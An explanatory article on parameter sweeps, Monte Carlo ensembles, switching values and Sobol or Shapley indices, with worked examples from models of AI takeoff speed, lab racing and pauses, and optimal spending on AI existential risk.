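# Parameter sweeps and Monte Carlo sampling in the sensitivity analysis of AI risk models

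## What a sweep and a sampled ensemble each tell you

Parameter sweeps and Monte Carlo sampling both test how far a model's conclusion depends on its inputs. In a parameter sweep, an analyst runs the model over a chosen series of values for one or two inputs and holds the others fixed. In Monte Carlo sampling, the analyst draws all the uncertain inputs at random, runs the model, and repeats this many times, often thousands. The collected results form an ensemble.

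Models of AI risk need this kind of testing more than most, because so many of their inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do all human cognitive work, but a model of when such an AI will arrive needs a figure for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will take over coding and then AI research, draws only some of its parameter values from data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

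Most AI risk models are one of four kinds. A closed-form economic model is a set of equations that an economist can solve on paper, for example to find the share of GDP a society should spend on lowering the chance of a catastrophe. A takeoff simulation computes, step by step through time, how quickly AI improves as AI systems do more of the work of improving it. To build a chain of expert-elicited probabilities, analysts split a catastrophe into steps, ask experts how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. In an agent-based simulation, many simulated actors, such as companies or governments, each follow simple rules, and the modeller records the results.

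### Inputs, central values, ranges and distributions

All four kinds have the same form on paper, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). Each x is an input, or parameter, a number that the model's author must choose or estimate. The output y is whatever the model computes, such as a date or a probability, and f is the model itself.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same forecasting group, contains a small example with three inputs. Here y is the time until an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The inputs are the factor u by which AI speeds up those engineers today, the time d in which the quantity u − 1 doubles, and the speedup U that would mark the arrival of an Automated Coder. If u − 1 grows exponentially, then

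y = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put u at 2, d at five months and U at 20 in mid-2026, which gives a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Those three figures are central values (also called "baseline" or "nominal" values), the single values an analyst gives inputs while not varying them. An input's range runs from the lowest to the highest value the analyst thinks worth testing. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound for u, and using it in place of 2 lengthens the wait to about 44 months.

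Monte Carlo sampling also requires a probability distribution over each range. Two people can agree that u lies between 1.04 and 4 but disagree about how likely it is to lie below 1.5.

### Spread, causes of spread, and cruxes

Once an analyst has the inputs and their ranges, they can ask how spread out the answer is, which input causes the spread, and which assumption would change the conclusion. People often treat these as one question.

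Uncertainty analysis describes the spread of a model's results. It addresses the question "How uncertain is the prediction?" (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*), and one way to answer it is to sample the inputs and look at the distribution of results. Sensitivity analysis then divides the spread among the inputs, showing, for example, that one input accounts for 70% of the variation in the output. Modellers often conflate the two, according to Saltelli and colleagues, and economists commonly write "sensitivity analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis, perhaps because of an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer.

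"Sensitivity analysis" also has a looser meaning. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Analysis of a Large-scale Computer Simulation Model* (Morton, Tejada and Zolan, 2014) uses the term for estimating how a model's outputs change when its inputs change. In this sense, an analyst can test an input that is hardly uncertain, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Sensitivity and Uncertainty* explicitly includes inputs "known with great accuracy". A sweep gives sensitivity in this looser sense. To divide the spread in the outputs among the inputs, the analyst also needs to know how probable the different input values are.

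A crux is an assumption that would change the conclusion if it were varied within its plausible or disputed range. Morton and colleagues, writing with a nuclear power station in mind, borrow a similar idea from the decision analysts Clemen and Reilly, who ask: "What makes a difference in this decision?" Their example is whether to replace the fibreglass insulation on some of the plant's pipes, which would cost a significant amount and expose workers to significant radiation. The inputs of interest are the ones that could change the decision from yes to no. The textbook *Sensitivity Analysis* uses the related term "factor mapping" for tracing which input values lead to a given outcome.

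An input can change the result a good deal without being a crux. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a guide for British officials, works through an imaginary project with a net social value of £582,000. Raising its equipment costs by 20% cuts that to £507,000, and raising them by 40%, the worst scenario considered, cuts it to £432,000. The result is sensitive to equipment costs, but the project remains worth doing. If the net value kept falling at the same rate, equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% before it reached zero.

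A switching value is the value of an input at which the conclusion changes, with the other inputs at stated values. For the project's initial investment of £2 million, the switching value is £2,582,000, where the net value reaches zero. Whether the investment is a crux depends on whether a 29% overrun is plausible, which we can't tell from the arithmetic.

In AI forecasting, one crux is the time-horizon trend. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and the AI Futures Model originally used those measurements to set the capability level of an Automated Coder. Forecasters disagree strongly about how far the trend will outpace an exponential, and this can lead to "vastly different predictions", according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. By mid-2026, the group behind the model had come to prefer coding speedup as its main measure.

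### A two-input model, worked both ways

A model with two inputs is small enough to follow in full. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His first, rough estimate is a distance divided by a speed. The distance, or gap, is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the second AI than the first. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training runs, about half an order of magnitude a year if one ignores AI's own help with research. So

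T = G / S = 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

Suppose the conclusion at stake is that takeoff will last at least five years. At the central values it holds. For the gap, Davidson considers anything from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. For the speed, take an illustrative range from half to double the central value, 0.25 to 1 order of magnitude a year. Two sweeps then give the following:

| Gap (speed at 0.5) | Takeoff, years | Speed (gap at 4) | Takeoff, years |
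|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | | |

Each sweep produces a curve, and the switching value is the input value at which the curve crosses five years. It is 2.5 orders of magnitude for the gap and 0.8 a year for the speed. Both values lie inside their inputs' ranges, so both inputs are cruxes. Anyone who accepts a speed of 0.5 a year but expects a takeoff shorter than five years must believe the gap is under 2.5 orders of magnitude, and can check that against the evidence.

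However, the gap's switching value is 2.5 only at a speed of 0.5. At a speed of 1, it is 5. The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An extra order of magnitude in the gap adds two years to takeoff at a speed of 0.5 but only one year at a speed of 1.

To build the ensemble, the analyst needs a probability distribution for each input. For most inputs, Davidson puts half the probability between the low end and the central value and half between the central value and the high end, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. Each draw consists of a random pair of gap and speed and the resulting takeoff time. A computer makes the draws with a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. Any finite number of draws leaves some Monte Carlo error in the reported figures. With enough draws, the toy model gives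 a median takeoff time of 7.1 years. Four-fifths of the draws fall between 2.4 and 17.2 years, the full range is 1 to 32 years, and the five-year conclusion holds in 66% of draws.

The sweeps can't produce the 66%, because they don't show whether a gap of 1 is likelier than a gap of 4. An analyst can't work out the switching values, 2.5 and 0.8, from the 66% either. Changing the distributions affects the percentage but not the switching values. For example, if the analyst keeps the same formula and ranges but spreads the gap's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8, the share of draws in which takeoff lasts at least five years drops from 66% to 56%.

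Morton and colleagues show the difference in their graphs for an equipment failure model. The sweep plots the model's output against the input k, the factor by which maintenance lowers a component's failure rate. The sampled version plots probability against the output, so k is on neither axis and its effect shows only in the shape of the curve.

The analyst can use the same draws for a sensitivity analysis. On a logarithmic scale, the gap accounts for about 70% of the variance in takeoff time and the speed for the other 30% (each share is a first-order Sobol index). Moving the threshold can change which inputs are cruxes, but it doesn't change these shares. If the conclusion is only that takeoff will last at least one year, it holds for every combination in the two ranges, so neither input is a crux, even though the gap still accounts for about 70% of the variance. If the threshold is seven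 and a half years, raising the speed from 0.5 to 0.54 is enough to overturn the conclusion, although speed is the less influential input.

A modeler can also combine the methods by fixing the gap at a stated value, sampling only the speed, and repeating this for other gaps. In these conditional ensembles, the five-year conclusion holds in 34% of draws when the gap is 2, 84% when it is 4, and all draws when it is 8.

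### The two reports on the 2023 takeoff model

The full model behind Davidson's report is far larger than G / S. It simulates spending, hardware, software and the growing share of research done by AI. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and built a public website for the model, which the group describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The site had a Monte Carlo report that summarised 10,000 samples of the inputs, and a separate parameter importance report, which Epoch AI called "a superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson's importance analysis was in effect a set of very coarse sweeps, because he moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value and kept the others fixed.

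The ensemble gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. The site's *Monte Carlo analysis* page also gave an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100. The importance analysis instead ranked the inputs, with the computing power needed to train human-level AI first and the gap second. A reader who wanted a switching value could change one input in the site's "playground" until the result crossed the line.

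A run with every input at its central value need not match the ensemble's median. In the full model, such a run gave a takeoff of about five years, noticeably longer than the median. Davidson gives two reasons. He redrew inputs whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The sampling also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In the toy model, the central run gives 8 years and the ensemble's median is 7.1, because the gap can fall to a quarter of its central value but rise only to double.

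With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model, updated with newer data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

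## Choosing the conclusion, the central values and the ranges

### Stating a conclusion that can fail

An analyst can't test "AI labs are racing too fast" with a sweep, because no number in the model's output marks the point where the statement becomes false. The analyst first has to turn it into a conclusion that can change as the inputs vary. Such a conclusion might be a sign (whether a pause lowers or raises the risk), a ranking (which of two forces does more to make labs race), a threshold (whether takeoff will last at least five years) or a choice of policy, such as how much to spend on lowering AI risk, which the economist Charles Jones has modeled.

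*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports its result as a date, which can easily be compared with a threshold. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries could keep up a voluntary pause in frontier AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly breaks it, the faster that country catches up. The other country then has less time to respond, and deterring a breach takes more monitoring, which both countries must pay for. At Gan's central values, cooperation can last until month 18.9. It can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but can't start if it costs twice as much.

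Whether the cost of monitoring is a crux depends on how long the pause needs to be. In Gan's example, cooperation fails once the trailing country could catch up in less than 6.89 months, and this critical time is proportional to the monitoring cost. After 12 months of pause, catching up takes 8.61 months, so a one-year pause remains possible if the cost rises by up to 25%. After 24 months it takes 5.74 months, so a two-year pause is possible only if monitoring becomes about 17% cheaper. Gan also has in mind a published plan for a five-year pause, for which even halving the cost would be far from enough. Because the answer differs for each length, the analyst should fix the required pause length before running anything. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever length makes the result look robust.

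### Mean, median or mode

A poor central value for one input affects the sweeps of all the others. When an input's distribution is lopsided, the analyst can choose the mode (the most probable value), the median (which has half the probability on each side) or the mean (the probability-weighted average).

Suppose a research programme has two stages that would each take 12 years at today's speed. AI will speed up each stage by some factor, independently of the other. The analyst thinks the factor is 1 (no speedup) with probability 40%, 2 with probability 30% and 10 with probability 30%. The mode is 1, the median 2 and the mean 4.

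| Central value used for both stages | Speedup | Length of programme, years |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 | 24 |
| Median | 2 | 12 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 |

The programme's true distribution has a median of 13.2 years and a mean of 13.9, and none of the three runs gives either figure. The run at the modes is the furthest off. It gives 24 years, the longest the programme can take, because no speedup is the most likely outcome for each stage, but the chance of no speedup in both is only 16%.

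With a single stage, the median speedup would have given the median length, because a larger speedup always shortens the stage and so leaves half the probability on each side. With a second stage, this is no longer guaranteed. Mean inputs give the mean output if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs or a product of independent inputs, so the mean is a natural choice for a chain of independent probabilities. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the model divides by the speedup.

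The median is usually the safer default for inputs that could be off by a factor of ten or more, because it is the same value on an ordinary scale as on a logarithmic one. An analyst who has also built an ensemble should report its median next to the central result, since the two can differ as much as they did in Davidson's full model.

### How the range makes an input look important

In the two-input takeoff model, T = G / S, speed's 30% share of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) came partly from its illustrative range. Here is what happens if only that range changes:

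| Range for speed | Takeoff across the sweep, years | Speed's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.625 | 10 to 6.4 | 4% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 16 to 4 | 30% |
| 0.125 to 2 | 32 to 2 | 63% |

The formula is the same in every row. With the narrow range, speed looks negligible, and it stops being a crux for the five-year conclusion because takeoff never drops below five years in the sweep. With the wide range, speed has a larger effect than the gap. The switching value is still 0.8, and it is worth reporting even when it lies outside the chosen range, so that readers with a different range in mind can judge for themselves.

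This problem is well known outside AI. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) warns that extreme bounds can produce unreasonable outputs and considerably different importance rankings. It describes a remedy from Paleari and Confalonieri, a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", in which the analyst collects the ranges that earlier users of the model chose, treats those ranges as uncertain, draws from them at random, and repeats the whole analysis for each draw. The shape of a distribution can matter as well as its width. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) reports that changing the inputs' distributions may reorder their Sobol indices.

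*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) gives a strict test for a ranking. An input is robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index across all the distributions the analyst considers credible exceeds the highest index of any other input. The takeoff model fails this test if all three ranges for speed are credible, because the gap's share falls as low as 37% and speed's rises as high as 63%.

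An analyst can avoid setting one input's range more generously than another's by using the same percentiles for every input, for example the 10th to the 90th. Alegre Canton (2026), in *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, does something similar for a model of interest rates and inflation, setting each input's range from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile of an earlier paper's distribution. Errors in inputs with different units can then be compared as percentages of each input's range. For disputed inputs, the range should also include the values that serious critics hold, even if the analyst finds them unlikely.

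A range can also be too wide for the model to work across all of it. Epoch AI cautions that its GATE model, which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, becomes unreliable for certain parameter ranges because the program may fail to find the true optimum. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.

### When inputs are correlated

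Choosing each range separately does not show which combinations of values are plausible. Suppose large gaps tend to go with fast growth in effective compute, perhaps because a longer takeoff gives investors more time to raise their spending. A sweep that doubles the gap from 4 to 8 and leaves the growth speed at 0.5 gives 16 years, but that speed is too low for so large a gap.

One fix is to vary the inputs together. If the logarithms of gap and speed are normally distributed around their central values, with the same variances as before and a correlation of 0.5, then doubling the gap raises the expected speed to about 0.63, and takeoff lasts about 12.7 years. Where possible, it is better to rewrite the model in terms of whatever drives both inputs (here, investment) and vary that.

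When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices also no longer show clearly where the variability comes from, as *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains. With the correlation of 0.5, the first-order Sobol index is 58% for the gap and 3% for speed, which leaves 39% of the variance unassigned. Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, studies an alternative from game theory that divides the joint part between the inputs. With two inputs, the Shapley effect of the gap is the average of the share of variance that learning the gap removes when speed is unknown and the share it removes when speed is already known. In the example, the Shapley effects are 77% for the gap and 23% for speed, which add up to 100%.

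### Gan's racing model: refit, or hold fixed?

In a calibrated model, the modeller sets some inputs by solving for the values that make the model hit a target. If an analyst then changes another input, the model will usually miss the target. "Holding the rest fixed" could mean either keeping the fitted values and accepting the miss, or refitting them so that the model hits the target again, and the two give different sweeps.

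The difference is large in the model from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three AI labs each choose what share x of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which starts with an Automated Coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A slower lab leaves more time for safety research, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so each lab bears only a third of the risk its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

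Gan defines V(x), the "value of a month", as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. (Hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, and a cumulative hazard H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).) In the main calibration V rises with x, and racing labs settle where

V(x) = N r + κ (N − 1) π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize share π is the part of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and Gan assumes it is 0.5. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Under a rule that binds every lab, the labs would instead settle where V(x) = r.

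Nobody has measured κ, so Gan sets a target of racing labs spending 50% of their computing power on capability research and solves for κ. At that share, V is about 8.3% a month. Discounting and the externality contribute 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, so the contest must contribute the other 7.5%, which makes κ 0.075. Two other targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, and a 75% probability of catastrophe during that period.

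If the prize share is cut from 0.5 to 0.25 and κ stays at 0.075, the right-hand side of the equation falls from about 8.3% to 4.5%, the labs cut their research share to 8.4%, and the catastrophe probability falls to 48.7%. If the analyst refits κ instead, it doubles to 0.15. The equation contains only the product κπ, which is unchanged, so the probability stays at 75%. A sweep of the prize share with refitting therefore gives 75% at every value for which the fit works.

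| Change | κ | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 50% | 75% |
| Prize share 0.25, κ held | 0.075 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Prize share 0.25, κ refitted | 0.150 | 50% | 75% |
| Research target 25%, κ refitted | 0.061 | 25% | 65.9% |
| 36-month takeoff, κ held | 0.075 | 33% | 66% |
| 36-month takeoff, κ refitted | 0.096 | 50% | 75% |
| 12-month takeoff, κ held | 0.075 | 95% | 79% |
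| 12-month takeoff, κ refitted | no solution | | |

Gan lists the 65.9% and the 48.7% in the same table, but they come from changing different inputs under different rules. The 65.9% is the risk if racing labs in fact spend only 25% on research, with κ refitted to match. The 48.7% is the risk if the prize is smaller and a head start matters as much as before.

The takeoff rows make a cleaner comparison because the same input changes in both. Gan refits the safety and research-speed inputs in all of them, so only the treatment of κ differs. The rows also show that a refit can fail, since no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff spreads the same 75% probability over fewer months, which makes each month spent at a given capability level more dangerous and slowing down less attractive. With a nine-month takeoff, V peaks at 16%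 research and then falls. A κ fitted at 50% would put the labs where their payoff is lowest, and any lab would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing at full speed.

The assumption of a 50% research share fails when takeoff is short. With κ held at 0.075, labs then race harder, at the 95% maximum. The assumption fails inside the plausible range, since by Gan's account the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. At the other end, the lowest 90th percentile among those forecasts is 3.6 years, which is longer than Gan's slow case of 36 months.

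### Which of the two to use

Economists have met this choice in their own models. Jørgensen (2020), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, criticises the common practice of changing an assumed input and leaving the estimated ones where they were, which he thinks "can produce misleading results". His formula adds the two effects. If a result h depends on an assumed input γ and a fitted input θ, then

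dh/dγ = ∂h/∂γ + (∂h/∂θ)(dθ/dγ).

The first term is the direct effect, with θ held fixed, and the second is the effect of refitting θ. In Gan's model, where γ is the prize share and θ is κ, the two terms cancel exactly.

Jørgensen's advice makes sense when the target is solid data. If outsiders had observed labs spending half their computing power on research, anyone who lowered their estimate of the prize would also have to assume a more sensitive contest to explain that observation. Policy changes are different. A tax that halved the prize would not change how the market responds to a head start, so the analyst should hold κ fixed and let the research share fall. Gan makes a similar case for holding κ fixed when takeoff length changes, since κ describes how the market rewards a head start. The 50% share is also an assumption of the scenario, so there is less reason to preserve it than if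 it had been measured. For a model like this one, it's best to report both sweeps and state which question each is meant to answer.

A related problem is that the prize share depends on the number of labs. Gan keeps the size of the prize fixed when moving from three labs to two, so the prize share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the right-hand side of the equation is 5.0% a month. Keeping the share at 0.5 instead would give about 4.3%.

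Refitting can also make an input that matters look irrelevant. When Gan varies the share of computing power that labs normally spend on safety and refits the model, none of the results change. When he raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% and keeps the fitted inputs fixed, the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs respond by racing faster.

The choice of which inputs to fit and which to assume can make a conclusion fragile. Alegre Canton shows this with a model of firms entering and leaving a market. The data can't determine all of the model's costs, so economists have to assume one of them. Ten of the studies he lists assumed the scrap value, which is what a firm recovers when it leaves, and four assumed the fixed cost of operating. An error in the assumed scrap value distorts the predicted effect of a tax only slightly, while a similar error in the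 fixed cost distorts it much more. In a monetary policy model, he finds that under some choices of what to assume, an error of a few percent is enough to overturn the qualitative conclusion.

### A central value that decides the ranking

Gan mainly asks whether the contest for the prize or the hazard externality does more to make labs race. The probability of catastrophe is 75% under racing and about 6% under a common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65% (the same averaging as in a Shapley effect), so it explains more of the gap than the externality does.

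That result uses a full-speed catastrophe probability of 75%, which Gan himself treats as the upper end of a range. He also refits the model at 25%:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month at 50% research | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
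| Average | 65% | 44% |

The average drops below half, so the externality now explains more. Much of the drop comes from the fitting. At the lower risk, a month of delay is worth only 1.7% to labs that spend half their computing power on research. Discounting and the externality still account for 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to account for only about 1 point, down from 7.5.

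The full-speed probability is therefore a crux for the ranking. Among all of Gan's one-at-a-time checks, the average falls below half only when this probability is 25%. It does not fall below half at 50%, so the switching value lies between 25% and 50%. For the weaker conclusion that removing the contest first closes most of the gap, the switching value is lower, between 15% and 20%. The conclusion that labs race faster than they would under a common rule holds at both 25% and 75%.

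If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is set below about 11.8%, no value of κ supports the 50% research share, so the decomposition can't be refitted. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median risks of 5% to 10%, and reasonably argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these unconditional estimates. But a reader who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries a 10% risk can't use the refitted model to determine which force matters more.

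## Running one- and two-parameter sweeps to find a crux

Once an analyst has fixed the conclusion, the central values and the ranges, finding the cruxes takes five steps:

1. Run the model with every input at its central value, and check that the conclusion holds there.
2. Move one input across its whole range in small steps, keeping the others at their central values, and record the output each time. Then put that input back and do the same with the next.
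3. Wherever the conclusion changes between two neighbouring values, find the switching value.
4. Rank the inputs by how far they move the output, usually in a tornado chart.
5. Vary the two strongest inputs together on a grid, and draw the boundary where the conclusion changes.

For step 3, the analyst can try values until the output hits the threshold, or set the output equal to the threshold and solve for the input. HM Treasury describes both methods for its imaginary project. Trial and error is fast if each try is the midpoint of the interval known to contain the switching value, since ten tries shrink that interval by a factor of about 1,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, says officials should at least run a sensitivity analysis and calculate switching values for their preferred option.

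Sweeping n inputs one at a time, at m values each, takes 1 + n(m − 1) runs if the m values include the central one, because all the inputs share the central run. For five inputs at 21 values each, that is 101 runs. A two-input grid takes m² runs, or 441. Mapping all ten pairs of inputs would take a little over 4,000 runs, and a grid over all five inputs about four million. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) warn in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, a review of over 100 papers on valuing investments under uncertainty, that mapping every pair becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The one-at-a-time sweep takes few runs and helps the analyst decide which pair to map.

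### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a society should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In the model, society chooses a share s of GDP to spend on mitigation every year for T years. At the end of that time humanity either goes extinct or survives, and the probability of extinction is

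δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−As), where A = −T ln(1 − ξ).

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever eliminate. The effectiveness ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central values are 1% for δ₀, 0.5 for φ, 0.5 for ξ and 10 years for T. With these values, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones explains in later slides.

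The benefit of mitigation is the remaining life that people keep. Jones values an American life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, which is about 180 times average annual consumption. He cuts this multiple by a quarter because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it to about 122. Multiplying by the removable risk, φδ₀ = 0.5%, gives a willingness to pay, W, of about 0.61, which means people would give up about 61% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the risk that spending can remove.

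The best s is the one at which another dollar of mitigation is worth exactly the consumption it costs. With Jones's assumptions, this means solving

e^(As) = A × W × (1 − s)².

The factor (1 − s)² appears because each dollar of consumption is worth more to people when they consume less. At the central values, A is 6.93 and the solution is s = 15.8%. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

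### The one-at-a-time results

Jones then moves each of the five inputs to one lower and one higher value:

| Input | Central value | Optimal spending at a low value | Optimal spending at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that spending can eliminate, φ | 0.5 | 5.9% (at 0.2) | 20.8% (at 0.8) |
| Value of life | $10m | 8.3% (at $5m) | 20.2% (at $15m) |
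| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 | 7.2% (at 0.2) | 12.5% (at 0.8) |

He also runs a case in which people place some value on one future generation, as large as today's population, and optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. Optimal spending is above 5% of GDP in all 12 of his runs. In some of them, the spending reduces the risk very little. With φ at 0.2, for example, society would spend 5.9% of GDP a year to bring the risk down from 1% to 0.93%.

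The figure of 8.3% appears twice because δ₀, φ and the value of life affect spending only through their product, W. Halving any one of the three has the same effect, so an analyst who notices this kind of structure can skip some of the runs.

Jones does not vary two other inputs, the discount rate and the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. The second sets the exponent in (1 − s)². Optimal spending would be 18.0% with an exponent of 1 and 14.2% with an exponent of 3, so this input matters less than most of those in the table.

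### When the best choice is to spend nothing

It is hard to see from the 12 runs how the case for spending could fail, so Jones also asks what would make optimal spending zero.

At s = 0, the left side of the equation for s is 1 and the right side is A × W, the benefit of the first dollar of mitigation divided by its cost. As s increases, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so if A × W is below 1, the two sides are never equal and the best choice is to spend nothing.

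When ξ is small, −ln(1 − ξ) is close to ξ, and the condition for spending nothing becomes

ξ × T × W < 1,

or effectiveness times years times willingness to pay. At the central values Jones gets 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. He points out that making φ, ξ or δ₀ five times smaller would bring the product down to 0.6 and optimal spending to zero.

The approximation is fine for intuition, but an analyst should compute switching values from the exact condition. At ξ = 0.5, −ln(1 − ξ) is 0.69, and the exact product is 6.93 × 0.61 = 4.23. Going by the approximate figure of 3, φ would reach its switching value at 0.167, a third of its central value. But if φ is 0.167, the full equation still gives optimal spending of 3.8% of GDP. The exact switching values, one input at a time, are as follows:

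| Input | Central value | Lowest value in the 12 runs | Switching value | Lowest value Jones considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Share that spending can eliminate, φ | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.118 | 0 |
| Extinction risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.24% | 0% |
| Value of life | $10m | $5m | $2.4m | $5m |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

The runs for φ and ξ stop at 0.20, just short of the values at which the conclusion fails. Jones's own ranges for ξ, φ and δ₀ extend past the switching values, so all three are cruxes. A sweep across the whole range makes this visible for φ and ξ:

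| Value of the input | Optimal spending if φ has this value | Optimal spending if ξ has this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.30 | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.80 | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 23.1% | 6.9% |

Optimal spending rises steeply once it is above zero, so the switching values depend little on the exact spending threshold. They are 0.129 for φ and 0.156 for ξ for the conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. For the much stronger conclusion that society should spend at least 5%, they are 0.185 and 0.182. Someone who accepts Jones's other inputs but thinks spending could eliminate at most a tenth of the risk should therefore reject all three conclusions.

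### A critic's value outside the range

The value of life is not a crux within Jones's range, because $2.4 million is less than half of the lowest value he allows. However, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, gives a reason to consider lower values. She notes that the usual government figure comes from risks such as car accidents, which kill people one at a time, and asks what the United States has paid to avoid a disaster that could kill everyone, using asteroid defence as her example. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, this implies about $0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, after the adjustment for people being ten years older.

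With a value of life ten times smaller, A × W drops to 0.42 and optimal spending is zero. Chevalier still finds Jones's main message "incontrovertible". She suggests that the public may be bad at judging small probabilities, in which case the asteroid budget is a poor guide to what people value. Her estimate also depends on a guess that the programme has halved the asteroid risk.

A higher extinction risk can offset a lower value of life, since only their product matters. With Chevalier's value of life, optimal spending rises back to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, the low end of the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers. So her asteroid figure overturns the conclusion only for people who also think the risk is below about 2.4%.

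Some objections to a model don't correspond to any of its parameters. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks whether society should plan for the worst of several plausible risk estimates, and how the answer changes if people learn more about the danger as AI develops. Jones's model uses a single probability and a single decision, so an analyst would have to change its equations to test either objection.

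### Ranking the inputs with a tornado chart

A tornado chart shows each input as a horizontal bar running from the output at the input's low value to the output at its high value. The longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, hence the name. If the analyst adds a vertical line at the threshold, any input whose bar crosses it can change the conclusion by itself.

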